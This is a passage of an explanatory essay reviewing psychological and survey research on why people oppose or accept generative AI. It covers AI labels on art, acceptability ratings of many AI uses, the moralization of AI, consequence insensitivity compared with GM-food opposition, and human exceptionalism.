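People can also rate AI work lower without opposing it. A reader who scores a story 4.7 instead of 5 may still be happy to read another, and few would protest over the difference. Raj and colleagues let readers give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI label had no detectable effect on whether they did. This is weak evidence, because the label didn't clearly lower ratings of the story in that experiment either. But the label can affect behavior in other ways. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative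 work* describes an experiment with slogans in the Netherlands and the United States, in which people found their task less meaningful and put less effort into it when they thought AI had done the creative part. This reaction is closer to a worry about human decline than to a judgment of the slogans.

Critics of AI art often like it when it isn't labeled. Chen and colleagues analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated. The typical participant got 60% right. Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favorite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures, so the critics chose one only slightly less often than the 52% expected by chance. The test appeared on a blog, so its participants don't represent the public, but poor quality can't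 be the only reason these critics object to AI art.

Participants thought a person had made their favorite picture 77% of the time, whereas other people judged the same pictures to be human work only 55% of the time. Some participants may have liked a picture more because they thought a person had made it. Others may have decided that a person must have made a picture because it moved them.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with poems, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that the poet was human. This held for AI poems as well as human ones, even though they rated the AI poems higher on average. Many people seem to assume that good art comes from humans. That could be a belief about what machines can do, or a habit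 from a time when every good poem they had read was written by a person.

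## Which beliefs predict whether people accept an AI use

A label experiment can test only one or two explanations of opposition to AI at a time. To compare more explanations, researchers ask people about many uses of AI, measure several beliefs about each use, and work out which beliefs best predict whether people accept that use.

### How to compare beliefs

Suppose people rate the acceptability of 100 uses of AI, and also say whether each one is risky and whether it is unnatural. The practical account predicts their opposition better if they reject the risky uses but don't mind the unnatural ones, while human exceptionalism predicts it better if they reject unnatural uses even when these seem safe. Researchers usually make this comparison with a regression, which gives each belief a weight. The weight is the expected difference in acceptance between two uses that differ in that belief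 but match on the others.

People may call a use risky or unnatural because they already dislike it, so a large weight doesn't prove that a belief causes opposition. The effects of beliefs that usually occur together are also hard to separate.

### A study of 100 uses of AI

For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans, recruited online to match the country's mix of sex, age and political affiliation. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

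Their list of 100 uses was half personal and half organizational, and ranged from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons. It included 20 items about how people treat AI systems, such as thanking an AI assistant. Each participant saw 12 items from one half of the list and, for each item, ticked any of five qualities that applied: the use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 to 7. The researchers had started with 12 possible qualities and kept the five that best predicted acceptance in a pilot study.

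Average acceptance ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. To test how well the five qualities predict acceptance, the researchers calculated the weights from 99 uses, predicted the acceptance of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 100. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptance. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so the other three qualities improved the predictions.

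The 91.4% figure applies to averages, each based on about 70 people's answers. Individual ratings varied much more, and only 36.7% of that variation came from differences between the uses. The study is therefore better at showing which uses people object to than at identifying who objects.

The researchers also calculated the weights separately for three groups of items:

| Quality | Personal uses | Organizational uses | Treatment of AI systems |
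|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +2.72 | +1.05* | +0.26* |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Risk | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.11* | −0.99 | −0.81* |

Each weight is the expected change in acceptance if the share of people who see that quality rose from 0% to 100%. For example, if the share who called an organization's use of AI unnatural were 10 percentage points higher, we would expect acceptance of that use to be about 0.26 points lower. An asterisk marks a weight too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

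Of the five beliefs, unnaturalness is the closest to an ontological objection, and it had a larger weight than risk in all three groups. But for personal uses, benefit had by far the largest weight.

The same share of participants, 33%, ticked "risky" for relying on AI for spiritual guidance and for having AI analyze your personality and suggest improvements. Yet spiritual guidance scored 3.03 for acceptance and personality analysis scored 4.99. Participants were 37 percentage points less likely to see a benefit in spiritual guidance (27% compared with 64%) and 37 points more likely to call it unnatural (73% compared with 36%).

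With the weights for personal uses, the gap in benefit accounts for about 1.0 point of the difference in acceptance (0.37 × 2.72), and the gap in unnaturalness accounts for about 0.6 points (0.37 × 1.59). Dishonesty and accountability together add less than 0.1 points, which leaves about 0.3 points unexplained.

This split is less certain than it looks, because people seldom saw much benefit in uses they found unnatural. Across all 100 uses, the correlation between unnaturalness and benefit was −0.62, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Someone who agrees with the pope that AI has no faith to share might say that an AI spiritual guide is unnatural and also that it benefits nobody. The regression would then attribute part of their opposition to the lack of benefit, even though the same ontological belief led to both answers.

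People's existing opinions may also have influenced which boxes they ticked. To check this, the researchers compared participants who accepted a use with those who rejected it. The two groups broadly agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which were unnatural (0.55), but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). Seeing a benefit may therefore depend heavily on whether a person already approves. When the researchers weighted both groups equally in scoring each use, the five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptance.

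People can also reject two uses about equally for different reasons. Relying on AI for medical advice without consulting a professional scored 2.98, almost the same as spiritual guidance, but 88% called the medical advice risky and only 23% called it unnatural. A more reliable medical AI would probably persuade some of these people. It is less clear what would persuade people who object to an AI spiritual guide.

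### What people may mean by "unnatural"

People who call an AI use unnatural may mean that it is unfamiliar or a little creepy, rather than that the activity belongs to humans alone. Participants with more experience of a particular use were generally less likely to call it unnatural, which suggests that some of the feeling fades with experience. But people may also mostly try the uses that never seemed unnatural to them.

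Some people who find an AI use unnatural still think it has benefits. For emotional support from AI during a personal crisis, 58% of participants ticked "unnatural" and 62% ticked "creates benefit", so at least a fifth ticked both. Average acceptance of this use was 4.25, slightly above neutral. A romantic relationship with an AI robot, which 97% called unnatural and only 11% considered beneficial, averaged 1.89. Many people seem to weigh unnaturalness against benefits rather than reject every use they find unnatural.

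The study also provides little evidence about some of the most disputed uses of generative AI, because none of its 100 items is about making art, music or fiction. Of two items on common chatbot uses, only 18% of participants found it unnatural to improve one's writing style with AI, and 8% found it unnatural to use AI for office tasks such as drafting emails. Acceptance of both was high, at 5.21 and 5.88, so few people seem to believe that machines should never write at all.

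### Tasks people want to keep human

Pew's June 2025 survey found equally large differences between tasks. Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas, including these eight:

| Task | At least a small role | No role |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
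| Providing mental health support | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% |

Seventy percent also accepted the use of AI to search for financial crimes. This fits the results of Eriksson and colleagues, whose participants rated AI fraud detection and AI spiritual guidance as equally risky but gave fraud detection an acceptance score of 5.60.

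People with more education were much more open to AI in science. For example, 85% of those with a postgraduate degree saw a role for it in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. But majorities at every level of education wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

Pew didn't ask people for their reasons, so human exceptionalism is a natural explanation for the answers about faith and love that the survey can't confirm. Some of the 73% may not believe in God and see no need for anyone to give advice about faith, and others may expect AI's advice to be bad. The 60% who want to keep AI out of government may worry about who would be accountable. The comparison also mixes different kinds of technology, such as weather models and chatbots.

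Human exceptionalism doesn't easily explain people's views on AI in mental health support. Such support seems to require human understanding at least as much as matchmaking does, yet more people wanted AI to have a role in it than wanted AI to have none. One possible reason is that many people who need a therapist can't get one.

People may also be more willing to let AI help with a job than take it over. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations and measured what they call moral repugnance, the view that using AI in a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. Therapists, clergy and childcare workers were among the occupations that people considered off limits, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

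Search Engine Journal's *The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs* reports scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and only 2.31 for search marketing strategists, on a scale from 1 to 7. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs According to New Study* (2026) adds artists and funeral workers to the jobs people most wanted humans to keep doing. This measure is closer to an ontological objection than "unnatural" is, because it explicitly sets the benefits aside.

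A general belief that humans are special can't explain by itself why someone accepts an AI weather forecaster but rejects an AI priest, since the person holds that belief in both cases. They must also see the two jobs differently, perhaps believing that a priest needs faith while a forecaster only needs to be right. The results by task therefore fit a narrow form of human exceptionalism, in which only people should fill certain roles, much better than a broad form in which machines are unwelcome in every role.

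People's explanations also vary with the task. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether developers should create various AI systems, and why. A language model sorted the explanations into cost-benefit reasons, which concern results, and rule-based reasons, which concern whether something is right in itself. Rule-based reasons were most common for an AI elementary school teacher, at 30%, and an AI lawyer, at 22%. Participants were also least willing to see these two systems developed, and only about 38% favored the teacher. For AI technical support, which most people welcomed, 91% of explanations gave cost-benefit reasons.

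Even for the teacher, only a minority of reasons were rule-based, and that category was broad enough to include the remark that "human interaction is better", which could be a claim about how well children learn.

### Beliefs and traits that predict who objects

In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) studied 296 students at Polish universities. Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to be less willing to work with generative AI, but the correlation was only −0.225. Willingness had a correlation of −0.435 with unease about humanlike AI and −0.562 with anxiety about interacting with AI. Squaring these correlations shows that belief in human uniqueness can account for about 5% of the variation in willingness, and anxiety for about 32%.

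Students who believed in human uniqueness also tended to be more anxious, with a correlation of 0.495. We estimate from the published figures that, among equally anxious students, the correlation between this belief and acceptance is about 0.07, which is close to zero.

This has two possible explanations, which the correlations can't distinguish. The belief may be irrelevant and seem to matter only because anxious students are more likely to hold it. Or the belief may make students anxious, and the anxiety may then make them reject AI. In that case, comparing equally anxious students would hide the belief's effect.

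The students were also judging AI as a work associate. Three of the four statements measuring their acceptance were about its usefulness to companies or to their own careers, and the fourth was about moral objections. A student who thinks only people can write poetry might still be happy to have a chatbot write reports.

**Religion.** The enthusiasm for AI in heavily Catholic Latin America suggests that religious belief doesn't by itself turn people against AI, and so does a comparison of individuals. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI in general is good or bad for humanity. The study sorted them into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The least favorable group was religious and socially traditional, with 49% calling AI good. But in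 three other religious groups, 60% to 61% called it good, compared with 54% in one of the most secular groups.

Which of the 11 groups a person belonged to explained only 0.7% of the variation in opinions of AI. The best single predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. The survey didn't measure human exceptionalism directly, so a question specifically about it might have explained more of the variation.

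Religious thoughts may make people more receptive to AI in some situations. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites Karataş and Cutright, who found that thinking about God increases acceptance of AI in decision-making.

**Gender and experience.** Mun and colleagues found that participants who were not men were about 15 percentage points less likely than men to want a given AI system developed, after accounting for other demographic differences. People who used generative AI more often were more accepting, and people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it, though the correlation was modest (0.22). Either practical grievances or human exceptionalism could explain these differences. For example, people who know about AI ethics may be more aware of AI's harms, or they may have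 studied the subject because they already had doubts about AI.

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans for the Sentience Institute, a research organization. They found that "substratism", prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material, was one of the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people gave to AIs. This is different from disliking generative AI, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still have no qualms about deleting it.

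Participants in the study by Eriksson and colleagues took a similar view. They strongly approved of using AI for office work and found it fairly acceptable (5.24 out of 7) for an organization to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. Believing that humans matter more than machines may make some people more comfortable using AI, because they regard it as only a tool.

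## Whether opponents would change their minds if the harms were removed

Someone who opposes generative AI only because of the harm it does should accept it once the harm is gone. Psychologists have asked opponents about this, using questions first written to study other moral issues, and most said that no benefit would change their minds. This is some of the best evidence that opposition rests on more than practical complaints, but psychologists have argued for a decade about what such answers mean.

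### Consequence insensitivity

Many people believe governments should ban the sale of human organs even if a legal market would leave people better off on average. In 1997 the psychologists Baron and Spranca called commitments like this "protected values", because people refuse to trade them for other goods, especially money. Someone who holds a protected value is *consequence-insensitive*, meaning they say they would oppose something however great its benefits or small its harms.

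Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted Baron and Spranca's questions to ask Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements:

| What it measures | Statement |
|---|---|
| Opposition | "I do not oppose this" |
| Consequence insensitivity | It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" |
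| Quantity insensitivity | Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much |
| Universalism | It would be "wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong" |

The researchers counted people as absolute opponents if they disagreed with the first statement and agreed with the second. They surveyed 859 adults in 2013 and excluded 56 who contradicted themselves by agreeing with both. Of the other 803, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those opponents were absolute. 80% of participants gave the same answer to each of the last three statements, so it made little difference which of the three the researchers used.

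The same team later surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found even more absolutism among opponents (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*). The overall levels of opposition in the table for those countries come from the team's talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019).

| Sample | Oppose genetic engineering | Opponents who are consequence-insensitive |
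|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 64% | 71% |
| United States, later survey | 65% | 81% |
| Germany | 83% | 87% |
| France | 91% | 93% |

Absolute opponents also found genetically modified (GM) food more disgusting. Scott and colleagues asked people to imagine someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolute opponents rated their disgust at 5.5 on average, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. The researchers believe many people reject the technology outright because it feels contaminated or unnatural, and that arguments about risks and benefits won't persuade them. Other psychologists have since argued that people mostly feel worry and suspicion about GM food, and hardly any disgust.

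Scott and colleagues' argument builds on *moral dumbfounding*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's term for insisting that something is wrong after running out of reasons. In the best-known examples, researchers describe a brother and sister who have consensual sex, or a family that eats its dead pet dog. People quickly condemn the act and may mention a possible harm, such as pregnancy. When the researchers reply that the harm can't happen in the story, people still say the act is wrong. Haidt concludes that the judgment comes from intuition and that people find reasons for it afterwards.

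### What the study of AI found

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar and three other colleagues, applies this approach to AI. Inbar also worked on the GM food surveys. Moralization turns a preference into a conviction about right and wrong, as when someone who merely disliked meat comes to think that eating it is wrong.

The first study measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and it surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The study measured how journalists write, which may differ from what their readers think. A headline about a company stealing artists' work also counts as moral language, but that complaint is not about whether machines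 should make art.

The next three studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would oppose it regardless of its benefits and risks. Most also considered it equally wrong however much it was done, and wrong even in places where people accept it.

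Absolute opponents make up between 22% and 44% of the public for the least popular use of AI, and at most 6% for the most popular. Opposition to GM food is much more common. Inzlicht emphasizes that people who moralize AI are a minority "despite how loud they are". They are also fewer than the half of Americans who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI, since many people worry about a technology without wanting to ban it.

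The researchers then tested whether people moralize each use of AI separately or AI as a whole. They used structural equation modeling, a statistical method that can test how few underlying traits are needed to explain a pattern of answers. If artists moralized only AI art and lawyers moralized only AI legal tools, each person would need a separate score for each use. A single score per person would be enough if mostly the same people moralized AI art, AI lawyers and AI partners. A single score, or factor, fit the answers best. The researchers concluded that people have a general moral feeling about AI and do not weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately.

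They also asked people to justify their views. Those who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons.

In the final study, the researchers invited earlier participants back 75 or 573 days later to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Each standard deviation increase in how much people had moralized AI in the survey was associated with 42% less AI use. If an average participant used AI for 50 out of 100 answers, someone one standard deviation above average, who moralizes AI more than about five in six people do, would use it for 29.

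People who moralized AI gave up a benefit to avoid it, in some cases more than a year and a half after the survey, so their survey answers were evidently sincere. The task is less informative about their reasons, because someone who boycotts AI to protect jobs, or who thinks a machine will grade unfairly, would have done the same.

The researchers have posted several versions of the paper, and their conclusions have become more cautious. An early version from 2025, which had only two studies, argued that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape the reasons people give later. It also reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses: art, companionship and law. The fourth was apparently chatbots, the most widely used kind of generative AI. A later 2025 version described most opponents as insensitive to risks and benefits, without making an exception for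 any use.

A third version added the headlines and the grading task, and described resistance to AI as "partly moral in nature". The latest version keeps that phrase and adds quantity insensitivity, universalism and the finding about practical reasons. The summaries of both versions omit the earlier claim that moral intuitions come first.

### Inzlicht's interpretation

Inzlicht draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does. He describes a colleague who refuses to use AI because it consumes too much water. After reading Andy Masley's articles on the subject, the colleague objects to AI's mistakes instead. When told that AI has become much more accurate, the colleague says the struggle of doing the work is the whole point. Inzlicht thinks such people are rationalizing a gut intuition. In a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), he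 calls their opposition "a global moral stance, dressed up in whatever practical language is available".

If he is right, few committed opponents will change their minds when power gets cleaner and models improve. But people could give the same answers for several other reasons.

### People may not believe in the benefits

A person who says that AI should be banned "no matter how great the benefits" may not believe that the benefits could ever be great. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, made this objection to research on opposition to GM food. They could not find one anti-GM pamphlet, book or website that condemned the technology while acknowledging its benefits. They compared the survey question to asking whether child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes and be unable to imagine the benefits, but they would still be objecting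 because of the harm to children.

An illustrator may interpret a question about AI art in the same way. If she has watched her friends lose commissions, she may be unable to imagine AI art with only minor risks, and so answer about the AI she knows. Her answer would count as consequence-insensitive, even though she objects because of the consequences.

One of Scott and colleagues' own results supports this interpretation. For comparison, they asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% of participants were absolute opponents. Most of them presumably objected to the dolphins' deaths and would have accepted a net that let every dolphin escape. People who strongly object to a harm can therefore give the same answers as people who object to the practice itself.

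Gray and Schein also reanalyzed the GM food data. Among absolute opponents, perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for legal restrictions, and explained more than 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. It predicted their views slightly better than those of other opponents. If absolute opponents didn't care about consequences, their support for restrictions shouldn't depend much on how risky they think GM food is.

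Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) rejected this criticism in a reply titled *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. They had already pointed out in their original paper that disgust can make people think a food is risky, so a belief in the risk may be a result of opposition rather than its cause. The correlation fits both explanations, so it can't show which is correct.

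Moral dumbfounding faces the same objection. Gray and Schein cite a 2015 challenge by Edward Royzman and colleagues, who found that many participants never accepted that sex between the siblings was harmless. People who don't believe that a harm has been removed will naturally keep giving it as a reason.

Some people may say they would oppose AI art even if it had great benefits and minor risks because they don't believe such art is possible. Researchers could check this fairly easily by also asking whether respondents could imagine such art and thought it was possible. If those who answered yes to both were just as likely as everyone else to remain opposed, disbelief would be a poor explanation.

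### Absolute opponents sometimes change their minds

People may also overestimate how firm their views are. Many packaged foods in the United States contain GM corn or soybeans, so many people who call genetic modification unacceptable probably eat GM foods regularly, though often without knowing it.

Attempts to persuade absolute opponents have had mixed results. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues asked 355 online workers to rate ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness and help end hunger. Of those who rated the arguments before answering questions about their opposition, 29% were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in later research that Inbar and colleagues presented in 2019, between 9% and 31% of absolute opponents changed their minds, depending on the kind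 of counterargument. The researchers concluded that such opposition responds specifically to moral counterarguments. So a sizable minority of people who say that nothing would change their minds can be persuaded, though perhaps not by facts about safety.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments in which 4,756 US adults read messages opposing crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments were both persuasive, but the moral ones strengthened people's moral conviction about the technology, while the practical ones weakened it. Some people may therefore have a moral conviction about AI because they have mostly heard moral arguments against it. This fits Ionela Bara's conclusion that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time better than it fits the idea that the resistance is a gut intuition they had from the start.

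### Objections to theft are also absolute

A rights-based objection is meant to hold whatever the benefits. Most people think doctors should never experiment on patients without their consent, even to produce a valuable drug. They would say this is wrong even if it happened to only one patient, or in a country where everyone approved. They would meet all three tests for absolutism, yet they don't object to medical research on patients who agree to it.

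A novelist who thinks that AI companies stole her books could give the same answers about AI. She would count as consequence-insensitive, though she might accept a model trained on licensed books.

The study's questions describe AI with harms removed and benefits added, but they don't change how companies obtained the training data. The finding about consequence insensitivity therefore can't distinguish people who object to AI-made art itself from people who object to how companies obtained the data. This problem is probably worse for art than for legal tools or romantic companions, because complaints about stolen training data focus mainly on creative work.

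### What the single factor could be

The single factor found to explain attitudes to different uses of AI could reflect a general moral feeling about machines or distrust of the companies that make them. Someone who thinks AI companies lie and break the law would have reason to object to their chatbots, image generators and legal tools alike.

Many practical objections apply to AI as a whole. An AI lawyer and an AI girlfriend may run on the same model, in the same data center, after training on the same books. A person who cares about electricity use or unlicensed training would object to both, either because of the consequences or because they think the training was wrong. People might also object to both out of political loyalty or because they tend to give extreme answers in surveys.

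Research on GM food provides some evidence against the distrust explanation. Scott and colleagues found that trust in the institutions involved, such as agricultural companies, did not predict support for restrictions once they accounted for perceived risks, perceived benefits and disgust. They also point out that activists have fought "golden rice", a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency in poor countries, even though nonprofits developed it. Researchers could test this for AI by describing the same chatbot as the work of a large technology company, a public university or a charity, and seeing whether people moralize it less when no company is involved.

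A single factor also describes differences between people, not differences between uses. Suppose one person rates their objection to AI art at 8 out of 10, to AI romantic partners at 9 and to office chatbots at 5. A second person rates them 3, 4 and 0. The first person's ratings are all five points higher, and a single factor captures that difference. It doesn't explain why both people object most to AI romantic partners and least to office chatbots.

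Opposition to AI varies widely by use, from 6% to 44% of people in the moralization study. Eriksson and colleagues could predict most of the variation in average acceptance from five beliefs about each use. People seem both to have a general attitude to AI and to judge each use on its merits. The word "global" in Inzlicht's summary describes only the general attitude.

### Why people switch arguments

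Inzlicht's colleague, whose objections move from water to errors to craft, may be rationalizing. But a person with three sincere objections would behave in much the same way, raising the next when one was answered. Someone who learns that a house has no damp can still turn it down because it is too expensive, and that doesn't mean he was hiding his real reason.

People also choose reasons to suit their audience. A writer who thinks the struggle of writing is what makes it worthwhile may expect a scientist to find this sentimental, and so start with water use because it sounds more objective. The last reason she gives may be the most important to her. That would partly support the view that practical complaints hide a deeper objection, but she is aware of her deeper objection. It may also be about human decline rather than the nature of machines, for example if she believes people need hard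 work to develop.

The same ambiguity affects the finding that people who moralize AI typically give practical reasons. Inzlicht thinks these reasons are a disguise. From Gray and Schein's account of GM food, we would expect the same finding for the opposite reason, because they think people base their moral judgments on the harms they perceive. Someone who believes AI is destroying jobs and poisoning the internet will talk about those harms, and may also say that AI should be banned whatever its supposed benefits.

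These explanations predict different responses when each reason is answered. Suppose a researcher asks people to list all their reasons at the start and rate their opposition from 0 to 10, then gives them strong evidence against one reason at a time. Someone with several sincere reasons might go from 8 to 7 to 5 as the reasons disappear. Someone who is rationalizing would stay at 8 and produce new reasons that weren't on the original list. The researcher would also have to ask whether the person found the evidence convincing, because a critic who doesn't trust Masley's figures has no reason to drop the complaint about water. Even then the test is imperfect, because a person with two reasons, each sufficient on its own, may stay at 8 until both are gone.

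### Can absolute opposition be reasonable?

Opponents who hold a sincere moral conviction are not necessarily mistaken. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarizes research showing that people experience moral convictions as objective and as applying to everyone. Such convictions are linked to intolerance of opposing views, but also to resisting the majority and taking part in politics. People who campaigned against slavery held such convictions.

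Inzlicht says people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence about consequences. He says the study measured *deontological* moralization, which means judging an act by a rule about right and wrong instead of by its results. He accepts that such rules are sometimes necessary but thinks they easily mislead people, and gives the condemnation of homosexuality as an example.

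His coauthor has considered the question in two essays. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, worries that people who moralize AI will withdraw from debates about how to govern it. Replying to readers, she said she wants critics to take part fully, and doesn't want them to stop moralizing AI. She thinks companies and politicians find it too easy to dismiss critics whose claims are inaccurate. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, published in August (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), she grants that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and how moralization works.

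A conviction can also be more reasonable than the arguments people give for it. A woman who exaggerates how much water a chatbot uses may still have a defensible belief that companies shouldn't train models on people's work without asking. Correcting her figures would improve the debate, but it wouldn't refute that belief.

### From moral conviction to human exceptionalism

The moralization study makes it hard to maintain that all opposition to AI is a practical calculation that people would happily revise. A minority of Americans say that they oppose particular uses of AI on principle, and people who moralize AI more are less willing to use it even when it would benefit them. But a moral conviction can be about almost anything, and belief in human exceptionalism is only one possible source. Four people who oppose AI art could all say that it should be banned whatever its benefits:

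| Why the person objects | Why they call for a ban whatever the benefits | What could change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Artists are losing work | They don't believe that the harm can be avoided | Evidence that artists keep their work |
| Companies stole the training data | Benefits don't excuse theft | Consent and payment |
| People will stop learning to draw | They think nothing could make up for the loss | Evidence that people still learn |
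| Only people should make art | The objection doesn't depend on consequences | A different view of art or machines |

Only the fourth person's objection is ontological. To identify such people, researchers would have to ask directly about the machine's role. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, asked whether machines should ever be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper notes that such questions measure opposition on principle, and that measuring opposition based on outcomes would require varying the weapons' performance, their legality and the harm to civilians. A survey about generative AI could likewise ask whether a machine should ever write a novel or comfort a grieving person, and separately vary whether authors were paid, whether anyone lost work and how good the result was.

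In nine studies, psychologists found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. The dislike remained even when the decisions turned out well. But these were decisions about who gets hurt or punished, and people may not apply the same standard to a machine writing a poem.

The early version of the moralization study contains a hint that opponents would sometimes change their minds. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits when the AI was an artist, a companion or a lawyer, but the researchers did not report this for the fourth use, apparently chatbots. Many people think it matters that artists and companions are human. AI lawyers were also among the systems that drew the most rule-based objections in Mun and colleagues' study. Human exceptionalism limited to certain roles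 would produce this pattern. Distrust of AI companies would not easily explain it, since the same companies make the chatbots. But opponents of AI art could have been thinking about stolen pictures, and opponents of AI lawyers could have been thinking about who would be accountable for a wrongful conviction.
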